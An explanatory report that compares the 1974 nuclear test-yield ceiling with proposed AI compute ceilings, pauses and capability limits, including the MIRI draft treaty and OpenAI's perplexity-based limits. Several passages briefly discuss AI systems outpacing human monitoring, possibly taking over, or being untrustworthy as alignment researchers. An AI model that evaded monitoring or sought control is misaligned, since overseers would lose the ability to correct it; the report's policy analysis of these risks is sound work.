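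The ceiling's clearest contribution was practical experience. By the time the negotiations opened, American and Soviet scientists had worked at each other's test sites, the two governments had exchanged data about them, and the Soviet Union had accepted foreign inspectors at a place it had kept secret for decades. Ifft recalls that at a 1998 reunion, many participants called the joint measurements life-changing. These contacts must have made it easier to discuss inspection in the 1990s, but it is hard to say how much they mattered, because Gorbachev had opened other military sites to inspectors around the same time.

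The 1996 treaty's monitoring network owes more to the critics of the 1974 ceiling than to the ceiling itself. In her speech against the ceiling, Thorsson argued that existing seismic stations could provide much of the data needed to monitor a full ban if governments shared their measurements. Two years later, on a Swedish proposal, the Geneva conference set up a group of experts to work out how to share them. The group spent the next two decades designing and testing a worldwide data exchange, which became the basis for the seismic part of the treaty's network.

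Living under the ceiling may also have helped the American laboratories accept a ban. For 16 years they had certified some of their largest warheads without exploding them at full power, and a ban required them to rely on calculation and non-nuclear experiments for every warhead. But they still opposed a full ban in the 1980s, so experience with the ceiling was not enough to persuade them.

### The ban today

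The 1996 treaty has still not entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries that had nuclear reactors or research programs when the negotiators wrote it. Clinton signed it on the first day, but the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority, rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Burr writes that Republican opponents forced the vote before the administration had made a serious case for the treaty. Opponents repeated the familiar objections that small secret tests might escape detection and that the country might lose confidence in its warheads.

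During Obama's presidency, Courthouse News' *Senators Weigh Plan to Endorse Nuclear-Test Ban* listed eight countries whose ratification was missing: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Russia became the ninth in November 2023, when it withdrew its ratification, saying it wanted to be on equal terms with the United States.

The ban has been more effective in practice than in law. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea conducted six tests between 2006 and September 2017. No country announced another test in the following eight years. The United States has accused Russia of small experiments that break the zero-yield standard. Russia denies this, and inspectors cannot investigate on site until the treaty enters into force.

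The restraint became less secure in the fall of 2025. On 30 October, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin told his officials to prepare proposals on whether Russia should get ready to test.

If either country abandoned its signature of the 1996 treaty and resumed underground tests, the 1974 treaty would still require it to notify the other side in advance and stay below 150 kilotons. Ifft noted in 2009 that the 1974 treaty and its companion remained in force, but he doubted that either side had the trained inspectors and equipment to apply the 1974 treaty at short notice.

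## What exactly do the AI proposals cap or halt?

The 150-kiloton limit appears as a precedent in the most detailed proposal for halting the development of more powerful AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a model treaty with a commentary on each article, written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. They cite the 1974 treaty to show that governments have agreed on numerical caps before, and they argue that a number avoids later disputes over the meaning of words. They credit the 1974 treaty with hindering the development of larger warheads "at least somewhat", a cautious claim that fits the later history of the MX and Trident II.

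In one draft proposal, artificial superintelligence means AI that is smarter than people at every mental task. The draft would cap the size of training runs, as the 1974 treaty capped the size of nuclear tests, but it would also restrict research and put most AI chips under inspection. Other proposals would limit the use of existing models, the production of chips or the measured ability of a model, and some set no numerical limit.

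### The MIRI draft agreement

Article IV of the draft would forbid any training run above 1e24 FLOP. Below 1e22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission. Between those two figures, a developer would have to report the run in advance, show its code and data to a new international office called the Coalition Technical Body, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Inspectors from either country could refuse or demand changes. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the Technical Body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

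The commentary describes these medium-sized runs as needing "reporting but not approval", which contradicts the article. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the same MIRI team, confirms that developers would need approval in advance.

Post-training has a lower cap of 1e23 FLOP, aimed mainly at existing models, because the draft treats any further training of a model made before the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 1e24 FLOP and published the parameters of many of them. Governments could not realistically stop people from using those models, but Scher and colleagues think they could stop anyone from modifying them heavily. Article IV does not specify whether several post-training runs on one model count together. Negotiators of the 1974 treaty had to settle a similar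 question about simultaneous explosions. Inspectors could deal with the problem by refusing permission, since the MIRI draft requires their approval for any run above 1e22 FLOP.

Older models would therefore have the same status as the large American warheads whose designers did their biggest tests before March 1976. The rule also gives developers a reason to finish their largest runs before the deadline, as Soviet testers did in 1975. MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one or two years after it wrote its explanation. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest run would be five to 25 times as large by then.

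To enforce the limits, the draft would require owners to keep any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At realistic settings, they perform about 1.6e16 operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 1e22 FLOP, the level at which permission becomes necessary, and two years to reach 1e24, the prohibited level. A cheat with a small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the first level but would struggle to reach the second.

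Factories could keep making AI chips, provided inspectors could track them. The United States and China, which would form the agreement's Executive Council, could cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and quickly build a superintelligence.

The 1974 treaty let weapon laboratories do any research that did not involve an explosion above the limit. The MIRI draft would restrict research itself, covering work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. The Technical Body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

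Scher and colleagues write that they are not excited about restricting research but see no way around it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement about sevenfold. To check that researchers obeyed, governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and they think intelligence agencies could largely keep track of them.

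Many uses of AI would remain legal. People could continue to use existing chatbots, as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips were running old models and not training new ones. If inspectors could not confirm this, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would still be allowed. The Technical Body could also grant exceptions, even above 1e24 FLOP, for activities that its director-general considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles. The United States or China could veto any exception.

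### How 1e24 FLOP compares with existing models

The proposed ceiling is about one-twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and one five-hundredth of its estimate for Grok 4. All 33 models that Epoch AI had identified above 1e25 FLOP by mid-2025 exceed it at least tenfold. Even some models that were cheap by the standards of the leading companies exceed the ceiling. MIRI gives about 4e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, and 5e24 for OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would affect many companies besides the few that can spend hundreds of millions.

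By this measure, the ceiling is far stricter than the 1974 one. The 150-kiloton limit was about a tenth of the yield of the largest Soviet underground explosions in the years before it took effect. A limit 500 times below those explosions would have been around 3 kilotons, not far from the one-kiloton ceiling that American physicists proposed in 1987. A ceiling of 1e24 FLOP would effectively be a halt for the leading companies. They could still run and lightly adapt their existing models, but they could not train a successor at anything near the present scale.

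The comparison overstates how much the ceiling would reduce the capabilities of new models, because methods have improved. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a training run of 1e24 FLOP could have matched GPT-4 by around the end of 2025.

The MIRI team gives several reasons for choosing this number but acknowledges that it is a guess. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws hold only while the methods and data stay the same, and they can't be used to predict when a model becomes dangerous. The team compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. It does not consider today's frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it wanted a margin because methods would improve further before the agreement was in place.

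A higher ceiling would have been easier to police, because a run of 1e26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more conspicuous than one of 1e24 on 1,000. MIRI's team gave this little weight. It also did not aim to keep every new model below the best existing one. Someone worried about jobs might want that, since even slightly better models could replace more workers. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, and its ceiling is below the current frontier only because it cannot tell how far above that frontier the danger begins.

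Scher and colleagues defend a limit below current practice by citing older arms agreements. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to retire more than 4,000 warheads. These precedents fit only partly, because the MIRI draft would not require anyone to delete a model.

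### The book's treaty and the global compute cap

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is closely related to the MIRI draft and uses the same numbers, including the limit of 16 H100 chips. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at MIRI. The annotations describe the 16-chip limit as twice what the book calls clearly safe. They also cite the Washington and START treaties and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

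The two drafts differ mainly in who decides. The book's draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15 countries, made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten rotating members. Under Article IV, a developer planning a run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would report it to the agency and could go ahead if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the wait. An exception would need two-thirds of the council's votes.

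In the book's version, the United States and China could therefore be outvoted on exceptions or on the ceiling itself. The MIRI draft gives each of them a veto, which its authors consider realistic because no agreement would work without both countries.

The proposals also differ on how to begin. Scher and colleagues describe a gradual version that starts with transparency and builds up to the full agreement. The annotations to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledge that governments may prefer smaller steps that leave the option of a shutdown open, but advise against this on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

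Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote an earlier draft treaty in 2023, built around what they call a global compute cap. It sets a "danger threshold" at 1e21 FLOP and a "moratorium threshold" at 1e24. Developers working between the two would have to show that they were following safety rules, such as outside audits and information security. Above 1e24 FLOP, governments would prohibit developing, transferring, possessing or using a model, for civilian or military purposes. Existing models are not exempt, so using GPT-4 would become illegal. The treaty also prohibits human-level AI regardless of how much compute its training takes, so it combines a ceiling with a ban.

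The MIRI and Miotti–Wasil ceilings use the same number but count operations differently. Miotti and Wasil count 32-bit operations, which are relatively precise. The MIRI draft counts operations either as they are or converted to a 16-bit standard, whichever gives the higher total. This rule, which a treaty about kilotons did not need, prevents a developer from halving its total by switching to less precise 8-bit arithmetic.

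### A pause button and a halt on chips

Some proposals pay more attention to how governments could enforce a limit than to its level. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "Compute Pause Button", a temporary halt to training above a critical amount of compute. They do not choose the amount, but they mention 1e25 FLOP for a run and 1e20 operations a second for a cluster as figures that regulatory proposals often cite. A cluster of that speed, roughly 100,000 H100s, could in theory complete a run of 1e25 FLOP in 28 hours.

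The paper proposes building limits into the chips themselves, for example by making a chip stop after a set number of operations or when its license isn't renewed. Governments would also keep a worldwide register of chips, require sellers to check who is buying, and control exports and production. The paper presents all this as a design for further work, since some of the hardware does not yet exist in usable form.

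The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 is milder. Crossing its compute threshold would bring a developer under oversight but would not make the training run illegal. The threshold is therefore a trigger, like the European one, but it would be set by treaty.

A "hardwired pause" proposed in October 2026 would instead halt the production of chips capable of training AI models. Scher and colleagues considered a similar measure as a fallback in case governments could not monitor chip factories or prevent smuggling. Banning new AI chips would make secret diversion less likely, but it would also give up their value for permitted uses, such as running existing models. They chose monitoring because they think the supply chain is concentrated enough to monitor. TSMC of Taiwan alone makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors.

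### OpenAI's limits on ability

OpenAI has proposed limiting what models can do instead of how much computation goes into them. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain annual rate. An international authority would inspect projects above a threshold of capability or compute, and those below it would need no license or audit.

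The proposals of November 2026 are more specific about what to measure. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for limits that developers would promise not to cross until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". He gave neither a first limit nor a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. His main worry was that, as soon as 2027, AI might speed up its own development faster than researchers can improve their monitoring.

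Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* explains that this measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and that a lower score is better. To calculate it, researchers give the model a text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They average the negative logarithms of those probabilities and then reverse the logarithm:

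perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one-half has a perplexity of 2, while one that gives it one-tenth has a perplexity of 10. Developers would therefore set a ceiling on ability by agreeing on a minimum perplexity.

A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on compute. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with fewer FLOP, its perplexity does not change, so the limit still applies. Scaling laws predict the average inside the perplexity formula, called cross-entropy loss, so a developer can estimate from small experiments how a large run will score. The developer can also check the score during the run.

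The MIRI team would also prefer to limit ability, but argues that developers can know a model's abilities only after training it, which may be too late. This objection applies less to perplexity because developers can forecast it. But the team also objects that cross-entropy loss is meaningless unless it is tied to what a model can do in the real world. Nobody can tell from a perplexity of 5 whether a model can design a virus. Training after the main run can also make a model much better at solving problems without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Pachocki and OpenAI both want to combine perplexity with other tests, which makes the limit more relevant but harder to express as a single number.

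Perplexity is also harder to check from outside. Other countries could estimate the yield of a Soviet test with seismographs, and inspectors can count chips and measure how much electricity the chips use. To measure a model's perplexity, inspectors would need access to the model and an agreed set of texts that its developer has not used in training. The result also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens, so companies would need a common way to convert their scores.

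Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, expanded the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed as principles that progress past each capability threshold should require evidence of sufficient safeguards, and that there should be "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes compared with people. They argued that people might be unable to control an AI system far beyond their understanding, even if its makers had aligned it perfectly with human wishes. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether developers can monitor a model's behavior, which has become harder as models have improved.

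The two principles could conflict. Suppose researchers proved that a much more intelligent system was safe. The developer could proceed under the principle of safeguards, but the limit relative to people might still require it to wait until society decided how far machines should exceed human intelligence, or until people's own abilities grew. Altman and Brockman would also let that limit rise with confidence in safety, but they do not explain how much weight each consideration should have.

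OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI also began publishing its perplexity figures, despite their commercial sensitivity. The post asks every leading developer to make the same commitment to human control but names none that has. It includes no limit, date or enforcing body. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman describes the plan as "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

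Companies already have a forum where they could settle those details. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* quotes Altman linking the proposal to the White House Accord of 29 September, in which OpenAI and five other companies agreed to develop safety standards. The accord is not legally enforceable.

### From oversight to a halt

The table lists the rules roughly from loosest to strictest. The order is uncertain for proposals without a numerical limit, because a limit on ability would hardly restrict anyone if set just above today's best model, but would stop frontier development if set at that model's level.

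| Proposal | Type of rule | What it limits | What stays lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Trigger threshold | Nothing outright; a compute line brings oversight | Larger runs, under oversight |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Limit on growth, with a trigger threshold | Yearly growth in frontier capability; no rate given | Smaller projects, without licenses or audits |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Ceiling that rises in steps | Measured ability; no level given | Development up to the current limit |
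| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Pause above a compute threshold | Large training runs; no level chosen | Smaller runs |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Ceiling with research restrictions | Runs above 1e24 FLOP; post-training above 1e23 | Existing models; runs below 1e22 FLOP, and those up to 1e24 unless the agency objects |
| Scher and colleagues | Ceiling with research restrictions | Runs above 1e24 FLOP; post-training above 1e23 | Existing models; runs below 1e22 FLOP, and those up to 1e24 with written approval |
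| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Ceiling, with a ban on human-level AI | Training, possession and use of models above 1e24 FLOP | Models below 1e21 FLOP, and those up to 1e24 with safeguards |
| "Hardwired pause", October 2026 | Halt on chip production | Production of chips capable of training | Production of other chips |

The most important difference between the compute ceilings is how they treat existing models. Miotti and Wasil's cap would take away services that people already use, while the two MIRI-related drafts would leave those services running and stop the next generation of models. The hardwired pause would slow the growth in the world's capacity to train models, whereas the ceilings would limit what developers could do with the chips they already have.

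### Limits that fall and limits that rise

As methods improve, a compute ceiling has to fall to stay equally strict. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 1e24 FLOP would have to drop to about 3.3e23 after one year, 1.1e23 after two and 1.2e22 after four. That last figure is close to the level at which the MIRI draft now begins to require permission, and sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in about nine days. Inspectors would then have to find very small groups of chips, and Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They conclude that on this path, enforcement without draconian measures could last only a few years.

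The proposals differ in how they deal with training methods that need less compute over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the threshold. The panel would use broad tests of ability, and could tighten the limit whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models. Miotti and Wasil provide for a conference in Geneva at least once a year, and their treaty recognizes that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. The MIRI draft would restrict research to stop methods from improving, so that the threshold can stay roughly where it is.

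OpenAI's limits would move the other way, starting at a level that developers consider safe and rising as monitoring improves. Altman has written that they "can increase over time" as human capabilities and confidence in safety grow. The European threshold may also rise, but nobody first has to show that AI has become safer.

The direction matters most when the parties cannot agree to change a limit. A compute ceiling that they cannot agree to lower becomes weaker every year as research continues, while a limit on ability stays as strict as before if they cannot agree to raise it. The two powers never lowered the 150-kiloton ceiling, which shows how easily such a limit can get stuck.

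The MIRI draft offers a partial remedy. If delay would be dangerous, the director-general of the Technical Body could change the compute thresholds at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the council decides by consensus. China or the United States could therefore undo a reduction by withholding its consent. In the book's draft, a majority of the council could keep the reduction in place, though both countries might be less willing to sign a treaty that let others outvote them.

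A rising limit is safer in a deadlock, but a company that reaches it has a strong commercial reason to argue that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI concedes that applying the standards will require some judgment. Without an independent body to make that judgment, the companies that want to proceed would decide for themselves whether they could.

### What would lift the restraint

The nuclear pauses usually had an end date or depended on the other side's conduct. Most of the AI proposals depend instead on progress in safety research, so someone has to judge whether researchers have made enough.

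Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. Their possible conditions for ending it include a strong research field with years of success at solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence. They also list strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Miotti and Wasil propose a shorter test. An international agency could lift their moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build the prohibited systems safely.

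The hardest condition to meet is probably proof that alignment methods work. MIRI researchers think today's systems are too weak to take over, so researchers can learn from their mistakes, but they would get no second attempt with a system strong enough to take over. They would therefore have to predict from weaker systems how their methods will perform on much stronger ones, and could not safely test the prediction. If governments demanded direct evidence, nobody could supply it, and the pause would become a ban.

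Supporters of a shorter pause think a few years could be enough, because AI systems around human level might do many years' worth of alignment research in a single year. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if a very careful developer tried it. But they argue that early systems may not be good enough to solve alignment, that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build, and that nobody could be sure the systems doing the research were trustworthy. The disagreement over how long a halt should last is therefore largely about how far people could rely on AI to do this research.

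OpenAI's first condition is narrower because it concerns monitoring a model's behavior rather than fully solving alignment. Developers could meet it sooner, and outsiders might be able to check it with agreed tests. But neither Pachocki's published proposal nor the company's post defines how well monitoring must work. Until developers settle that, a company that stopped at the limit would not know what it had to achieve before continuing.

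## What would a training-compute ceiling leave open that a pause would close?

Under a training-compute ceiling, developers could still make better models by improving their methods, giving a finished model more post-training, or training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. A halt to all new training would close these routes, because each sets or changes a model's parameters. Neither rule would stop people from running existing models or letting them compute for longer before they answer.

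Most proposals add other rules to their main one, as the MIRI draft does with its limits on research. The table below compares four rules on their own. Two are ceilings on training compute, one at 5e26 FLOP, the size of the largest run known to Epoch AI, and the other at 1e24. Both count only the main training run. The halt to training forbids anyone to set or change the parameters of a general-purpose model, even in a small experiment. The halt to chip production stops factories from making chips capable of training, but owners keep the chips they have.

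| Route to more capability | Ceiling at 5e26 FLOP | Ceiling at 1e24 FLOP | Halt to all new general-purpose training | Halt to training-chip production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Closed above today's largest | Closed above 1e24 | Closed | Open until developers run short of existing chips |
| Better algorithms and data | Open | Open, but only for small models | Mostly closed, since researchers cannot run training experiments | Open |
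| More post-training | Open | Open | Closed | Open |
| More computation when a model is used | Open | Open | Open | Open, within the existing stock of chips |
| Training on the outputs of stronger models | Open | Open, but only for small models | Closed | Open |
| Deployment of existing models | Open | Open | Open | Open, within the existing stock of chips |

### Raising capability without a larger run

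Better methods get more from the same number of operations. Some are new algorithms, such as the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Others improve the data. Developers once trained on web text with little cleaning, but they now filter it, choose the mixture deliberately and add text that other models have written for particular tasks. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, yet a tenfold efficiency gain each year over the almost six years between them would make the newer one about a million times more efficient. A limit on FLOP would not restrict data cleaning.

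In post-training, a developer takes a model that already predicts text well and trains it toward a narrower goal, for example by rewarding it each time it solves a mathematics problem. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, came from this kind of training. On some benchmarks they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Rough calculations from 2023, listed in Ho's article, suggest that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would.

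If a ceiling counts only the main training run, a developer could move computation into post-training. Negotiators could prevent this by counting all training together or by giving post-training its own limit, as the MIRI draft does.

Using more computation when a model is run also improves results. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of running models on benchmarks and found that much recent progress was possible only with costlier models. It also found that the price of reaching any given score fell five- to tenfold a year, so a result that only a rich company can afford one year may be cheap two years later. Some harmful uses are already cheap. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post by a MIRI researcher,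 cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one copy takes only a few. If a copy needed ten chips, the 100,000 chips that trained a model could afterwards run 10,000 copies at once. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks governments might have to monitor the use of models as well as their training if letting them compute for longer made them dangerous. He adds that dangerous amounts of computation might only be possible on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

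Distillation is training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Learning from these worked answers takes much less computation than learning from raw text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of BERT's capability for about 3 percent of the training compute. A ceiling counts the operations used to train the small model but not those used earlier to train the larger one. Under a ceiling of 1e24 FLOP, developers could still distill models as large as Grok 4. Distillation is limited because it mostly moves existing ability into models that need less compute. Companies can also refuse rivals access to their models, but not after publishing the parameters.

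Deployed models also help people build better ones. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very-high-effort pieces of code rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later, which it takes as a sign that AI was helping them. Such help would continue under every rule in the table. Withdrawing deployed models is also hard to verify. The strongest models with published parameters take up about one terabyte, so anyone can copy them onto a single disk, and Barnett doubts that a government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

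The halt to chip production does the least to stop larger runs. At realistic speeds, 100,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 5e26 FLOP in about 58 days. Over a year, the same chips could reach about 3e27 FLOP, six times the largest known run. Governments also do not know where all the existing chips are. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

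### When a run of 1e24 FLOP catches up

A fixed ceiling loosens as methods improve, and a short formula gives the speed. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of g each year. If an older run used R times as much compute as the ceiling allows, a run at the ceiling will match it after this many years:

years = ln R ÷ ln g

GPT-4 used about 2e25 FLOP, so R is 20 under the lower ceiling. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, it reaches the ceiling in ln 20 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.7 years. Grok 4 used 5e26 FLOP, so R is 500, and the same rate gives 5.7 years. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so the last column counts from then.

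| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 1e24 matches 2e25 | Years until 1e24 matches 5e26 | Date at which a 1e24 run would match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 5.7 | Early 2031 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 | 3.5 | End of 2028 |
| 16-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 | Autumn 2027 |
| 60-fold | 0.7 | 1.5 | Early 2027 |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others of models released between 2012 and 2023. The rate covers only the main training run, not gains from post-training, so it is probably too low for recent models. Its confidence interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

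The sixfold rate is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and then assumed that the score depends on training compute in this way:

C = k × ln F + b

Here C is the capability score, F is the training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same family differ in size but share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the strongest models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) a year, or about six. The weak point in this estimate is k, which rests on only 12 models. One Llama family implies a fourfold yearly efficiency gain and another implies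 a twentyfold gain, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

The two highest rates come from the MIRI post, which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. For each of several capability levels on an index of ten benchmarks, its author measured how quickly the least compute used to reach that level fell. The median was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels the author trusted most was 57-fold, which the post rounds to 60. Rates for single levels ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold, and one commenter argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable. The commenter still expected the compute needed for one high level to fall about 13-fold over the following year. The author guessed 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

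The MIRI figures measure how fast later developers reach a level that somebody has already reached with more compute. Followers can distill the earlier model, and they know that the goal is attainable. These rates are suited to estimating when a small run will match Grok 4, which already exists, but they are a poor guide to when one would surpass every existing model, because there would be no stronger model to learn from. A ceiling of 1e24 FLOP might therefore allow rapid progress up to today's frontier and much slower progress beyond it.

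The estimates also depend on using Grok 4 as the target. GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, according to Epoch AI. With GPT-5 as the target, the gap is 100-fold instead of 500-fold, and the four rates give 4.2, 2.6, 1.7 and 1.1 years. Ho's best guess in February 2026, counting all forms of training, was a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. For the 500-fold gap, that range gives 1.6 to 9 years. Governments could not safely plan a treaty around any one of these estimates.

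### Would methods keep improving under a cap?

All these rates come from years when developers' computing power was growing, both for their largest runs and for the experiments that led to them. Researchers with less compute would try fewer ideas and might find fewer good ones.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the main training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute the original researchers used to develop each one. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4e19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One run at the lower ceiling would use 25,000 times as much. Barnett found that a limit as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, or eight H100 chips per researcher, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

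The study may understate how much compute innovation requires. It counts only published experiments, not failed ones, and it leaves out later tests that showed whether an idea worked at scale. But it covers a period when compute was plentiful. Researchers under a cap might use their allowance more carefully and concentrate on methods that suit small runs, which would make the cap less effective. The compute used to develop a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, Barnett expected it to reach 1e24 FLOP by 2028, so a cap at that level would begin to restrict experiments as well as finished models.

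Neither ceiling in the table limits the number of runs, however. The chips needed for one run of 5e26 FLOP could instead carry out 500 runs of 1e24 FLOP. Under a ceiling of 5e26 FLOP, developers who could not train a larger model might use the freed computing power for experiments, much as Soviet testers held more explosions after 1976. Those experiments could speed up research on methods.

A stronger reason to expect slower progress under a ceiling is that some methods bring larger gains as runs grow, so part of the measured improvement in methods is an effect of scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress it measured to the change from the LSTM to the Transformer. In its experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. The benefit of that one discovery kept growing with every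 larger run, and a ceiling would stop that growth. The evidence comes from very small experiments, though, and Epoch AI notes that the estimate for large runs extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

Other methods fail when developers try them on larger models. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that some methods had little benefit or even did harm until developers used them in large runs. Researchers limited to runs under 1e24 FLOP could discard such a method because they never saw it work.

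Data does not obviously have the same limit. A company can buy better examples, write harder practice problems and check answers more carefully without a large training run. If Ho is right that data explains much of the recent gain, a cap would lower the yearly rates less than if scale explained it. Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

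### Capability gains in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's releases in 2025 are the clearest example of progress without a larger run. GPT-5 came out in August, about five months after GPT-4.5, and took less training compute because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. That gain is about equal to the average yearly gain at the frontier, which they put at 0.55.

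They also estimate that about 0.3 points of that yearly gain would remain if training compute stopped growing, so a ceiling at today's largest run might cut the speed of progress by a little less than half. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.05 points, which would take 1.9 years at 0.55 points a year and 3.5 years at 0.3. The uncertainty range for progress at constant compute is 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the same jump could take anywhere from about two years to about ten. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from compute and half from software, which is close to the central estimate but is not independent evidence for it.

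Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B below the MIRI ceiling, using about 7.8e23 FLOP. That was roughly a tenth of the compute used for Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, yet the newer model did better on a range of benchmarks. It also wrote much longer answers and cost more to run, so part of the gain came from moving computation from training to use.

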